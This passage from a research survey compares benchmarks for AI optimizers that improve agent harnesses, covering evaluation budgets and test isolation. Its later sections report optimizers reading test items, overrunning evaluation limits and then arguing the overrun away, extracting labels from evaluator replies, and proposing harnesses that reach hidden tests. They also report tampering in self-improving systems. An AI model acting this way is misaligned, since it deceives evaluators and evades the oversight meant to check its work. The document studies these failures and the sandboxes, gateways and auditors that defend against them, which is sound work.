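Ursekar and colleagues took a simpler approach in HarnessOpt-Bench, choosing a target model for each task so that the starting harness would score somewhere in the middle. The starting scores are 0.34 on OfficeQA, 0.46 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.24 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. GAIA is a deliberate exception, where the starting harness is a stub that scores zero.

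A simple model shows why the middle is a good place to start. Suppose an edit doubles the odds of success on every case, and the test consists of 100 cases with one rollout each:

| Score before | Score after | Lift | Lift in standard errors of the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 2.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.024 | 1.1 |

Scores are noisier in the middle, but the lift grows by more than the noise does.

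However, a middling average score doesn't guarantee room to show skill. An agent can score 0.60 by solving every case 60% of the time, or by always solving 60 of 100 cases and never solving the other 40. Doubling the odds of success on each case changes nothing in the second situation, which may partly describe GPQA. A benchmark designer can check by running the starting harness several times and measuring the success rate on each case.

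### Three starting harnesses on two tasks

To test how much the starting point matters, Ursekar and colleagues repeated their experiment on GAIA and Terminal-Bench with three starting harnesses each. One was a stub that solved nothing. The others were working agents, including OpenCode, which was the agent to be improved here, not the optimizer's coding harness. Each starting harness got 45 runs, from five models in three coding harnesses, and everything else stayed the same. The lifts and model averages below are calculated from their reported gains.

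| Task | Starting harness | Start | Mean normalized gain | Mean lift | Lowest and highest model average | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Stub | 0.000 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.18 to 0.40 | claude-opus-5 |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 0.475 | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.05 to 0.28 | claude-opus-5 |
| GAIA | Research agent | 0.596 | 0.023 | 0.009 | -0.06 to 0.13 | claude-opus-5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Stub | 0.000 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.27 to 0.35 | claude-sonnet-5 |
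| Terminal-Bench | Shell loop | 0.241 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.06 to 0.22 | claude-opus-5 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 0.380 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.01 to 0.03 | claude-sonnet-5 |

The gain shrinks steadily as the starting harness gets better, even after normalizing for the smaller room for improvement. For the strongest starting harnesses, the mean improvement was less than one test case on either task.

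A benchmark can show a large average gain without separating the optimizers well. On Terminal-Bench, all five models gained a lot when they started from the stub but ended up close together, perhaps because any competent model can write a basic terminal agent. They differed most when they started from the shell loop. On GAIA, the gap between the best and worst models was about 0.2 from all three starting points, although the mean gain fell by more than 90%.

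The top model on Terminal-Bench changes with the starting harness, as Ursekar and colleagues point out, but claude-sonnet-5 led claude-opus-5 by only about 0.02 from the stub and by less than 0.01 from OpenCode, so either lead could be chance. A reversal on GAIA is more convincing. From the stub, gpt-5.6-sol averaged 0.38 and kimi-k3 0.29, but from OpenCode, gpt-5.6-sol averaged 0.08 and kimi-k3 0.23. Building an agent from almost nothing and improving one that works may be somewhat different skills.

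The starting harnesses differ in design as well as in score, so the experiment can't show that the score alone causes the decline. A small gain also doesn't prove that there was little left to gain. The OpenCode version used on Terminal-Bench was the slow build that scored 0.227 below the standard release, so a gain of at least that much was possible in principle. The optimizers improved its score by 0.012 on average. The cause of the slowness may have been hard to fix from inside the harness.

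### A minimal and a sophisticated agent

VeRO includes a similar but smaller comparison. Ursekar and colleagues tried out different instructions on two GAIA agents, a simple one called Pawn and a sophisticated one called Knight. Pawn has a 25-line prompt, reads only text files and stops after 20 turns. Knight has a 140-line prompt, reads PDF and Excel files, has a tool for checking its own work, and can take 40 turns. Both use the same target model. Each went through 16 optimization runs on GAIA questions, and the table gives the results in percentage points on held-out GAIA questions and two related benchmarks.

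| Test | Pawn: start | Best lift | Mean lift | Knight: start | Best lift | Mean lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 19.5 | +11.5 | +5.7 | 43.7 | +6.9 | +2.7 |
| FACTS | 54.7 | +10.5 | +0.5 | 64.7 | +5.6 | +2.7 |
| SimpleQA | 68.9 | +13.3 | -2.1 | 84.4 | +4.5 | +1.0 |

Ursekar and colleagues compare the best lifts and conclude that simpler agents have more room to improve. The mean lifts, calculated from their run-by-run results, support this only on GAIA. On the other two tests, Knight gained more on average, and Pawn got worse on SimpleQA. Pawn's results also varied more between runs, which tends to raise the best of 16. Even on GAIA, the best runs gained only ten and six questions out of 87.

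The simple agent was arguably easier both to improve and to make worse. That can still be useful in a benchmark, since an optimizer needs skill to avoid the bad changes.

### What normalized gain does and doesn't correct

Suppose that optimizer A takes an agent from 0.00 to 0.25 on 100 cases, while optimizer B takes a different agent from 0.60 to 0.70. Going by lift, A did two and a half times as well. But B could never have gained more than 0.40. Normalized gain corrects for this:

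$$g_A = \frac{0.25 - 0}{1 - 0} = 0.25 \qquad g_B = \frac{0.70 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.25$$

These equal gains would show equal skill if every remaining failure were equally easy to fix, which is unlikely. Suppose the target model can't solve 20 of the 100 cases with any harness. Then the highest possible score $c$ is 0.80, and the share of the reachable room that each optimizer captured is

$$\frac{\text{final} - \text{start}}{c - \text{start}} = \frac{0.25}{0.80} \approx 0.31 \text{ for A, and } \frac{0.10}{0.20} = 0.50 \text{ for B}$$

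Nobody knows $c$ in practice, but it is at least as high as the score of a good existing harness. The 68 unsolved USPTO cases suggest that it can be far below 1.

The remaining failures also get harder as the starting agent improves. A's 25 cases may be the easiest of the 100, and a basic loop that calls the model and returns its answer might be enough to solve them. B's agent had presumably solved those already. B could also break cases that its agent already solved, whereas A had none to break. In VeRO's most successful run on terminal tasks, the improved agent passed 12 tasks that the original had failed and failed 6 that the original had passed. The net gain of six tasks therefore comes from 18 changed results, some of which are just randomness.

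All of this suggests that B showed more skill, but a mature agent can also contain an obvious fault. The established terminal agent in the same VeRO study had a type error that crashed 11 of the 89 tasks, and two of three optimizers found it. (The repair helped less than one might expect, because only three of those 11 tasks passed afterwards in one run and one in the other.)

Normalized gain is safest for comparing optimizers that began from the same harness on the same task. It then gives the same ranking as lift, because the denominator is the same for every optimizer. It is less reliable for comparisons across tasks or starting harnesses, and averaging it across tasks assumes that a tenth of the remaining room is worth the same on every task. HarnessOpt-Bench avoids that assumption by ranking the models within each task and averaging the ranks.

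### Weak or strong starting agents?

The main advantage of a weak starting agent is practical. Lifts are large, so it takes fewer runs to show that an optimizer has done something useful. But much of the lift may come from work that any good coding agent can do, and the optimized agent may still not be worth using. Runs that started from the GAIA stub ended at an average of 0.31, well below the 0.475 that OpenCode scored before any optimization.

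A strong starting agent is closer than a stub to the deployed agents most users would want improved. It also tests whether the optimizer can leave working parts alone. On GAIA, gpt-5.6-terra made the research agent worse on average in all three coding harnesses. The stub could not have revealed this failure because its score can't go below zero. However, the gains on a strong agent are typically about 0.01, which is impossible to measure with 36 or 66 test cases and a few runs.

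A working but unsophisticated agent seems the best default if a benchmark can include only one starting agent. It separated the models most clearly on Terminal-Bench, and OpenCode, the middle starting agent on GAIA, separated them at least as well as the other two there. Ideally, a benchmark would also include a strong agent, with more test cases and runs, and report the two results separately. An average would mostly reflect the weaker agent, because its gains are larger.

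## How should the evaluation budget be set and enforced?

An optimizer with unlimited evaluations could try thousands of small changes and keep whichever scored best, so the benchmark would largely measure how much someone was willing to spend. A budget gives every optimizer the same opportunity to learn from the target agent, and it makes deciding what to evaluate part of the skill being tested. However, benchmarks define the budget in very different units, and each unit leaves something out.

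### What to count

| Benchmark | Budget for one optimization run | What it leaves uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| VeRO, main experiment | 8 evaluation calls, each a full pass over a split | Length of rollouts; the optimizer's own tokens and tool calls |
| VeRO on Terminal-Bench | 89 or 178 rollouts | The same |
| HarnessOpt-Bench | For each visible split, 100 calls and four passes over the cases; also a cap on target-model tokens | The optimizer's own tokens |
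| AGL-SKILL | $5, $10 or $25 for the optimizer and target agent together | Time; number of evaluations |
| Meta-Agent Challenge | 12 or 24 hours, with quotas on model and search services | Number of evaluations; the optimizer's own tokens |
| Evo-Bench | 20 evaluation calls, 1,000 optimizer steps and 48 hours | Tokens and money |

Evaluation calls are the simplest unit. In VeRO's main experiment, eight calls came to roughly 400 to 800 rollouts, depending on the task. But if the budget counts full passes over the validation set, a small test uses as much of it as a full evaluation. In one Evo-Bench run, the optimizer added a faulty verification step that crashed 159 of the 160 validation cases. Huang and colleagues report that the optimizer's local checks had missed the fault, so it lost one of its 20 evaluations. With a budget in rollouts, it could have tried the candidate on two or three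 cases first, using under 2% of the rollouts in a full pass.

Ursekar and colleagues switched to a rollout budget for VeRO's Terminal-Bench study because a full pass over the 89 tasks cost about $180. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a comparison of four optimizers, also gives each optimizer the same number of rollouts and doesn't count final scoring toward the budget. That seems right, since a more precise final score helps the benchmark's readers and not the optimizer.

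Rollouts can differ a lot in how much compute they use, however. On OfficeQA, Ursekar and colleagues found that the agents submitted by claude-opus-5 in mini-swe-agent used about four times as many target-model tokens per rollout as those submitted by gpt-5.6-terra in the same coding harness. An optimizer can get more work out of the same number of rollouts by making its target agent run several attempts in parallel. HarnessOpt-Bench limits this by capping total target-model tokens. *Beyond Prompts* instead limits the time, turns and tokens of each rollout, and gives a score of zero to any rollout that exceeds a limit.

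A budget set in dollars puts all expenses on one scale. Tsui and colleagues charge the optimizer's calls and the target agent's calls to the same account, so an optimizer that thinks for longer can afford fewer tests. This is probably the closest match to what a paying user cares about. But prices change, so repeating the experiment a year later with the same models and the same $10 could give a different ranking.

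Similarly, how much an optimizer can do within a time limit depends on speed. In three of the five domains of the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues give each run its own GPU to serve the target model, so one run can't slow down another. For software repair and terminal tasks, they use commercial services, which may be faster on some days than others. Even with identical servers, an optimizer whose own model responds quickly gets more done in 12 hours.

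None of these budgets limits what the improved agent costs to run afterwards, which is a separate question.

### More candidates or more precise scores

Suppose an optimizer has 400 rollouts. It could run 8 candidates on 50 cases each, or 40 candidates on 10 cases each. If a candidate's true success rate is $p$ and it runs once on each of $n$ cases, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

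When the true success rate $p$ is 0.5, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.07 with 50 cases and 0.16 with 10. The standard error of the difference between two candidates is larger. If they run on separate cases, it is about 0.10 with 50 cases each and 0.22 with 10 each. An edit that raises the success rate by 0.05 would be hard to detect with either number of cases.

This doesn't mean that 50 cases are always better, because more candidates also mean more chances to find a good one. Suppose that the candidates' true scores are roughly normally distributed around 0.5 with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the optimizer picks the one with the highest measured score. The expected true advantage of its choice over an average candidate is about

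$$m_k \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \text{SE}^2}}$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, 1.42 for 8 candidates and 2.16 for 40.

| Plan | Standard error of each score | Advantage if $\sigma = 0.05$ | Advantage if $\sigma = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 candidates on 50 cases | 0.07 | 0.041 | 0.193 |
| 40 candidates on 10 cases | 0.16 | 0.033 | 0.223 |

The two plans break even when $\sigma$ is about 0.10. Above that, the candidates differ enough that testing many of them roughly works better than measuring a few carefully. Rough tests may be enough early in a run, when one edit might repair a broken tool and another might break the agent. Later edits tend to be smaller, so they need more test cases.

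The model is crude because it treats candidates as independent guesses, whereas a good optimizer bases each one on what it learned from the last. Learning this way probably favors larger evaluations, because they are more likely to reveal faults the optimizer can fix. A fault that affects 5% of cases has a 92% chance of appearing at least once among 50 cases, but only a 40% chance among 10.

A search can end up relying entirely on small, noisy evaluations. *HARBOR* (2026) searches over combinations of harness features, and in the run it presents as typical, all 19 evaluations used the smallest permitted sample of 8 tasks. The winner solved 2 of the 8, and the version with no features switched on solved none. If all 19 had a true success rate of 5%, at least one would still solve 2 or more of its 8 tasks about two thirds of the time.

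A common compromise is staged evaluation, which *ParetoSaddler* (2026) describes as a small screening test for every candidate followed by a broader evaluation of selected ones. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tests each edit on six training cases and runs all 65 development cases only if the score on those six improves. On GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, it reached 67.7% on the development cases after 391 rollouts, while Meta-Harness peaked at 61.5% after 1,400. Screening may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Both scores come from the search, not from a held-out test.

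A six-case screen is also a weak filter. If the target agent solves each case half the time and the old and new versions each get six independent rollouts, an edit that changes nothing will appear to improve the score 39% of the time. An edit that raises the success rate to 60% will appear to improve the score 53% of the time. The broader evaluation can catch many of the useless edits that pass the screen, but good edits that fail it are lost unless the optimizer tries them again.

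*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) spends part of its budget on working out why the agent fails and the rest on evaluating fixes. It argues that the quality of the diagnosis is the bottleneck, because more evaluation helps only if the optimizer can propose good candidates. It also recommends several independent searches over one long one. This advice comes from experience with one optimizer. Ursekar and colleagues note that VeRO has not tested the same choice, between one session with many evaluations and many sessions with one each.

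### What a larger budget buys

VeRO tests budget size most directly. Ursekar and colleagues ran the default version of their agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times on each task at each of five budgets: 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 calls.

| Task | Held-out score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.119 at 2 calls, 0.195 at 8, 0.170 at 32 | Rises, levels off through 16, then falls |
| TAU-Bench Retail | 0.412 at 2 calls, 0.528 at 32 | Rises throughout |
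| GPQA | Between 0.600 and 0.630 | Flat |
| MATH | Between 0.890 and 0.897 | Flat |

The score on SimpleQA also depended on the budget, so the budget affected scores on all three tasks where good tool use helps, but not on the two reasoning tasks. This fits the earlier finding that a harness had little room to improve scores on the reasoning tasks.

The fall on GAIA is the most surprising result, because an optimizer with 32 calls could stop after 8. Ursekar and colleagues think that longer runs drift toward prompt edits, which become less reliable. That may be true, but the fall from 0.195 to 0.170 is only about two questions out of 87. The same agent and model, also with eight calls, averaged 0.26 on GAIA in VeRO's main experiment, so the score varied between the two experiments by more than twice as much as the fall. The rise from 2 calls to 8 is about 0.08, which isn't much larger than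 that variation.

The experiment also kept a limit of 200 turns at every budget. An optimizer that used all of its calls would have had about 100 turns per evaluation with a budget of 2, but only about 6 with a budget of 32. Some of the fall could therefore come from having fewer turns to read and think between evaluations. Benchmark designers who raise one limit should check whether another now constrains the optimizer.

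Tsui and colleagues found that a larger budget helped only slightly. Without guidance, optimizers with $25 beat those with $5 in two thirds of the pairings of benchmark and coding harness, and the average gain was only 0.03. A quarter of the optimizers with $25 stopped with more than $5 unspent.

The effect of a larger budget varies by task. On LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the mean score rose from 0.61 to 0.69, with gains at each budget increase in all three coding harnesses. LiveMath accounts for about 60% of the average effect. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the optimizers already scored close to 1.00 with $5, so more money had little room to help. A larger budget seems to matter when improvements remain that take repeated testing to find. Evo-Bench's two single-run comparisons, in which both models improved with each budget increase, are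 consistent with that.

Since the effect depends on the task, a benchmark designer should run a small pilot at several budgets before fixing one. Another option is to measure progress throughout the run. Evo-Bench reports the best validation score so far, averaged over all 20 permitted evaluations:

$$\text{AnytimeVal} = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{t=1}^{20} \max_{i \le t} S(H_i; D_{\text{val}})$$

An optimizer scores higher on this measure if it finds a good harness early rather than at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, 51.4 to 50.1, although GPT-5.6 Sol had the slightly better final test score. The measure rewards efficiency only in evaluation calls, so it doesn't limit the resources an optimizer uses between them.

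### How optimizers spend their allowance

In HarnessOpt-Bench, the limit on calls hardly mattered. Ursekar and colleagues found that the median optimizer made 8 of the 200 calls it was allowed across the two splits (4%), but used 83% of its case allowance. In 101 of 180 runs, the optimizer used up its cases on at least one split. The optimizers mostly ran a few large evaluations. On OfficeQA, which allows 588 case evaluations in total, that would be about 60 cases per call.

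The worked example above suggests that this is sensible for comparing similar candidates but wasteful for finding obvious faults. The case limit also gives different precision on different tasks. Four passes over the validation split let an optimizer score four candidates once each. Near the starting score, the standard error of one pass is about 0.05 on OfficeQA, which has 98 validation cases, and about 0.07 on Terminal-Bench, which has 36. Equal precision would require more passes on the smaller split, which would still cover a narrower range of cases.

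Using the whole budget doesn't guarantee a good result. In Evo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.7 Code were the only optimizers to use all 20 evaluations, and they finished first and eighth out of nine. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran its last two evaluations on unchanged code. Repeating an evaluation can reduce noise, but Huang and colleagues interpret these repeats as perfunctory, made after the model had run out of ideas.

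Lu and colleagues looked for features of a run that predict its final score. The number of evaluation calls had little predictive value, while longer gaps between calls and a longer total runtime correlated with higher scores. They conclude that successful optimizers think more and test sparingly. But their analysis adjusts only for the task, not for the optimizer's model. Claude Opus 4.6 used all of its 12 hours in eight of nine runs on the reasoning tasks, while Kimi K2.5, which scored much lower, never did. The correlation could mean only that stronger models work for longer.

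### Should the optimizer's own model use have a limit?

The optimizer's share of the total cost depends on how expensive the target agent is to run. In VeRO's Terminal-Bench study, a single pass over the tasks cost about $180, while the optimizer's own model calls cost between $2.41 and $3.13 for a whole run. Doubling the optimizer's thinking would have added about 1% to the total cost. In the AGL-SKILL experiments, the target agents were much cheaper to run, and about two thirds of the spending went to the optimizer. In Evo-Bench, where all optimizers had the same limits on evaluations, steps and time, the cost of the optimizer's own calls ranged from under $1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to over $500 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

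The reason to limit the budget is to separate skill from spending. On Evo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.3 and GLM-5.2 scored 43.5 for under $40. These results don't show whether GLM-5.2 would have matched GPT-5.6 Sol at similar spending, or whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have kept its lead on a smaller budget.

HarnessOpt-Bench meters the optimizer's tokens but doesn't limit them, because its purpose is to estimate what each model can achieve when its own compute is not the constraint. Ursekar and colleagues then checked whether runs that used more tokens did better. For each run $r$ of a given model, coding harness and task $c$, they took the base-2 logarithm of the optimizer's output tokens, $x_{cr}$, and the normalized gain, $y_{cr}$. They subtracted the average of the three runs in that group from each and fitted one slope to all 180 runs:

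$$y_{cr} - \bar{y}_c = \beta\,(x_{cr} - \bar{x}_c) + \varepsilon_{cr}$$

The subtraction removes any constant difference between models, harnesses or tasks, whereas Lu's analysis removed only differences between tasks. The slope was -0.005 per doubling of tokens (95% interval -0.055 to 0.029), so they detected no link between an optimizer's token use and its gain.

This evidence is limited. The interval still allows a gain of nearly 0.03 per doubling, which would matter between two models whose token use differs by a factor of eight. The optimizers also chose how many tokens to use, and if they used more when a run was going badly, that could hide a real benefit. The analysis suggests that chance differences in run length don't explain much, but it can't show what would happen if every model had the same token limit. Testing that would require an experiment that assigns different limits at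 random.

A strict token limit doesn't allow every model the same amount of work, because models divide text into tokens differently, and a strict dollar limit favors cheap models. For measuring ability, it seems best to fix the evaluation budget, give the optimizer a generous limit that stops only extreme spending, and publish the optimizer's cost next to its score. For choosing a product, a single dollar budget covering both the optimizer and the evaluation is more useful, because the buyer pays for both.

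### Metering and enforcement

If a budget is stated only in the instructions, the optimizer can exceed it, as Claude Code did in VeRO's test without enforcement. VeRO therefore permits the optimizer to run the target agent only through an evaluator that meters usage. The optimizer names a saved candidate and a set of cases. If enough budget remains, the evaluator retrieves that version of the code, runs it on those cases, stores the results and deducts the usage from the budget.

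This works only if the optimizer can't run the target agent in some other way. An optimizer with a command line and a working key for the target model could run any number of private rollouts. HarnessOpt-Bench prevents this by keeping the real keys in a model gateway outside the optimizer's sandbox. The gateway also records token use by the optimizer and the target agent, and labels each request so that the benchmark can attribute tokens to individual rollouts. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues combine a similar gateway with a scan of the optimizer's code, since an agent could also get around a quota with a leaked key or a local model.

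A limit on rollouts is easier to enforce than a limit on tokens or dollars, because the number of rollouts in a request is fixed before it starts, so the evaluator can refuse a request that would exceed the limit. Token use and dollar cost only become clear as the evaluation runs. If it reaches the limit partway through, the evaluator can either stop it, which wastes what the optimizer has already spent, or let it finish and exceed the limit. This may explain why unguided runs in the AGL-SKILL experiments with a nominal budget of $5 spent an average of $6.46 on the spreadsheet benchmark. At $25, average spending was below the limit on every benchmark, so the overshoot mattered most for the smallest budget and made the comparison between budgets slightly less accurate. A gateway could avoid most of this overspending by reserving the maximum possible cost of each request in advance and refunding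 what the request doesn't use.

The optimizer should also be able to see its remaining budget. Lu and colleagues found that optimizers rarely checked how much time they had left and often ran out in the middle of their work. Evo-Bench shows the remaining evaluations, steps and time throughout the run. Planning within a known budget is part of the skill being tested, but software can track the budget more reliably than the optimizer can.

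## How is the optimizer kept away from the test data?

An optimizer that has seen the test questions could write the answers into the target agent's prompt, and the agent would then score well without being better at its job. Benchmarks limit what the optimizer can learn from each split. They do this in different ways, but none of them can fully control what is already on the public web or in a model's training data.

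### What each split reveals

In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues make disclosure part of the formal problem. Evaluating a harness $H$ on a set of cases $Q$ produces two outputs:

$$F(H, Q) \rightarrow (\hat{s}, \varphi)$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the average score, and $\varphi$ contains the result and trace for each case. The optimizer receives both for development cases, only $\hat{s}$ for validation cases, and neither for test cases. A separate server scores the test cases after the optimizer nominates a final candidate.

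The optimizer needs detail to find out why an agent fails, but it needs only a score to choose between two candidates. If it could read the validation traces, it could fix those particular failures, and the validation score would be a weaker measure of performance on new cases. Choosing the best of many average scores also causes some overfitting, but that is a separate problem. The nominated candidate has to stay frozen for a similar reason. If the optimizer could revise its work after seeing the test score, it would be using the test split as a second validation split.

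An average hides individual results only if it covers enough cases. HarnessOpt-Bench lets the optimizer choose which validation cases to run, so it could run a single case and the average would be that case's result. Requiring a minimum number of cases per validation request would prevent this.

Other benchmarks use only two splits:

| Benchmark | Development | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
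| HarnessOpt-Bench | Questions, result per case, traces | Average score | Nothing before nomination |
| Meta-Agent Challenge | Result per case and overall score, but not the answers | No separate split | Nothing before the time limit |
| AGL-SKILL | Labeled examples | No separate split | Nothing before the agent is frozen |

VeRO has all three splits for only three of its five tasks. GAIA's official test set is private, so Ursekar and colleagues chose candidates on 87 validation questions and reported scores on the same 87. For GPQA they chose candidates on the development questions and kept 100 others for the test. They argue that dividing these small datasets further would have left too few questions in each part. That seems reasonable for GPQA, which still has an untouched test split, but the GAIA scores are not fully held out. VeRO's Terminal-Bench study had no held-out tasks, so it measured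 gains on the same tasks the optimizer could study.

Similarity between cases in different splits also matters. Two bugs from the same software project share code, so what an optimizer learns from one may help with the other. Lu and colleagues divided their software repair tasks so that few projects appear in both splits. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a study of agents that repair security flaws, excludes its training projects from every evaluation benchmark. However, five of the projects that supply its tasks for accepting or rejecting candidates also appear in one of the benchmarks.

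### Rules that exist only in the prompt

Ursekar and colleagues also tested what happens when nothing enforces the rules. They gave Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, the GPQA agent, all 198 questions and an unrestricted command line. In the prompt, they told it not to look at test data, not to edit the evaluation code, and to run at most eight evaluations each on the training and validation splits. GPT-5.4 then checked each of the optimizer's 258 messages against a written list of what was allowed, and flagged 10 violations. Four exposed the optimizer to test items, and six exceeded the evaluation limit.

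The ten flags cover fewer than ten incidents. Two of the exposure flags cover one request and its result. All six budget flags refer to the same overrun, which by the optimizer's own count was nine training evaluations against a limit of eight. The optimizer noticed the ninth and argued that it didn't count because one version had been run twice.

The prompt was also confusing. It set a budget for a validation split that didn't exist, and it restricted evaluation to training and validation cases while instructing the optimizer to start with a baseline run on the test split. However, the instruction not to look at test questions or answers was clear, and the optimizer broke it.

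This may have been carelessness. The optimizer first displayed a test item while waiting for an evaluation to finish, apparently to check the format of the data. The judge didn't flag any answers written into the agent. The one optimized version with a reported test score got 62%, close to the starting agent's 60% in VeRO's main experiment. So there is no sign that the optimizer used what it saw. But readers of a benchmark can't easily tell whether an optimizer has used an answer in its context, so it is safer to keep the optimizer from seeing test data.

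This run shows that a written rule can fail even when the optimizer has little to gain from breaking it. A single run can't show how often optimizers break such rules, or whether newer models break them less often. A model labeled the run, and Ursekar and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

### Building the rules into the infrastructure

VeRO filters the optimizer's requests. A viewer shows cases only from permitted splits, and the file tools can reach only permitted parts of the codebase. This design lets researchers connect many coding agents, but the filters have to cover every tool an agent could use to read a file.

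In The Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues keep the optimizer in one container and the answers for both splits in another. Containers are isolated environments with their own file systems. The second container also runs the submitted agents and returns the results. Scoring on the test split also requires a secret key, which is added to the optimizer's container only after development has ended.

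Separate containers still have to exchange messages, and these can leak answers. In one run, GPT-5.3-Codex obtained the labels of all 591 development questions in the science domain from the evaluation service's replies. The labels didn't help on the test, which uses different questions. An evaluation service can prevent such leaks by returning only scores and standard error codes, and by running submitted code where it can't read the answers.

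HarnessOpt-Bench keeps the held-out data, the model providers' credentials and the software that enforces the budget outside the optimizer's sandbox. This is probably the strongest of the three designs, because it doesn't depend on predicting how an optimizer might try to reach the data.

The target agent also needs limits on its access, because it runs code written by the optimizer. It has to see the test questions but shouldn't be able to see the answers. *CoHARL* (2026), which trains a model and its harness together on coding tasks, therefore checks every proposed harness for attempts to reach the hidden tests that decide whether a repair works. In one search, the check rejected all six proposals for such attempts, leaving no usable candidate. In the main run, a code inspection found no such access in the five harnesses that had passed the check.

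*CoHARL* cautions that inspecting the code can't rule out other channels, and that six rejections don't give a general rate. Much less depends on the inspection if the tests are added to the environment only after the agent has finished.

### Auditing finished runs

An audit can find attempts to cheat whether or not the infrastructure blocked them. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, an auditing agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 reads the code, logs and scores of each finished run and labels it clean, suspicious or cheating.

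Lu and colleagues needed examples of misconduct to test the auditor. Models nearly always refused when asked outright to attack the benchmark, so the researchers ran the optimizer without a working key for the target model, which made an honest solution very hard. Seven of the eight trials produced clear violations and one produced a valid agent. The auditor agreed with a human annotator on all eight.

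Eight trials are too few to establish that the auditor is reliable. Even with perfect agreement on all eight, the true agreement rate could be as low as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Only one trial was clean, so the test provides almost no information about false alarms. An auditor that labeled every run as cheating would have agreed with the human on seven of the eight. Violations under such artificial pressure may also be easier to spot than those in ordinary runs.

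The auditor flagged 5 of the 117 ordinary runs. Lu and colleagues report that none of the five had an inflated test score, and they kept all five in their averages. Three flagged runs by GPT-5.3-Codex scored well below that model's other runs on the same tasks. In software repair, for example, the flagged run scored 0.060 and the other two scored 0.412 and 0.408. This suggests that the isolation worked in the flagged runs, but it doesn't show whether it worked in any runs the auditor missed.

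Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tested auditors on a much larger scale in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They had a model insert pairs of edits into real harness changes, one that broke an integrity rule and a harmless one in the same place. This produced about 1,800 examples with known labels for each of two tests. In the first, they pointed the auditor to the lines in question, and Claude Opus 5 judged 90.4% of the examples correctly. In the second, which is closer to a real audit, the auditor had to find the bad edits itself. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of them and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones.

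Those error rates matter when misconduct is rare. If one edit in twenty were bad, only about a third of that auditor's flags would be correct:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.867}{0.05 \times 0.867 + 0.95 \times 0.093} \approx 0.33$$

A flag is therefore a good reason for a person to look at the run, but not sufficient to disqualify it.

Wang and colleagues then audited published runs of five self-improving systems and found possible tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system. Some of these findings must be false alarms. The auditor they used, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits in the earlier test, so an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Their definition of tampering is also broad and includes inaccurate records and missing data, whatever the intent. The rates don't apply to benchmarks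 where the optimizer can't access the scoring program, but they are a good reason to block that access.

### Answers on the public web

Isolation protects only the benchmark's own copy of the test data. Many benchmarks reuse public questions, and the answers may be available elsewhere online. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that VeRO has no safeguard against an optimizer that finds the answers there. The Meta-Agent Challenge allows 2,500 web searches in each phase of its science domain, although its test questions come from GPQA Diamond, a public dataset.

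The target agent can also find answers while it is taking the test, even if the optimizer isn't trying to cheat. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often this happens on six medical benchmarks. The paper's main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, retrieved a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older and widely copied collection of exam questions. It did so for only three of 149 questions from the newer Humanity's Last Exam.

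They estimate that such leaks raise scores by up to 4%. The estimate is rough because it compares questions with and without leaks, assuming both groups are equally difficult. Medical exam questions are also copied unusually often. Still, an error of that size would exceed the average gain from the strongest starting harnesses in HarnessOpt-Bench, which was about one percentage point.

If the starting harness already searches the web, a leak raises its score too, and much of the effect on the lift may cancel out. The problem is worst when the optimizer adds web search to an agent that didn't have it, or to a stub that starts at zero, because every answer the new agent finds online then counts as an improvement.

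The simplest control is to cut off internet access. Tsui and colleagues route the optimizer's model calls through a proxy that also blocks the web. *Reinforcement Building* runs its optimizer in a sandbox without a network connection and also stops the target agents from downloading the official fix. Liu and Han discarded their early coding runs because of this kind of leak. For research tasks, a fixed document collection can replace live search.

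If a benchmark has to use the live web, blocking the sites that host datasets helps but isn't enough, because answers also appear on forums and exam preparation sites. Its developers should also publish the search logs so that others can look for leaks.

### Answers in the training data

Either agent's model may have seen the test items during training, and a sandbox cannot remove what a model has memorized. Lu and colleagues list this among their benchmark's limitations. Their mathematics test uses competition problems from 2024 and 2025, which models released in 2026 may well have seen.

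The effect of memorized test data depends on which of the two models has memorized it. Every optimizer on a given task works with the same target model, so memorization by the target affects them all in roughly the same way. It may still distort the lift if a new prompt mainly helps the target recall answers. Memorization by an optimizer's own model is a bigger threat to the ranking because it can give one optimizer an advantage. That model could put relevant facts into a prompt without having access to the test split, and perhaps without anyone recognizing where the facts came from.

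Searching the submitted harness for the expected answers is easy and catches those copied word for word, but it would miss paraphrases and hints. Ursekar and colleagues report that the submitted harness in their BrowseComp-Plus example contains none of that benchmark's answers.

New or private questions are a better safeguard. Arjmandi used a private set of tasks to compare coding harnesses, partly because earlier studies had found that models' performance changes abruptly at their training cutoff. But outsiders can't inspect private questions for errors. A benchmark could use a private test split and publish it when a new one replaces it.

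### Strategies that fit the benchmark

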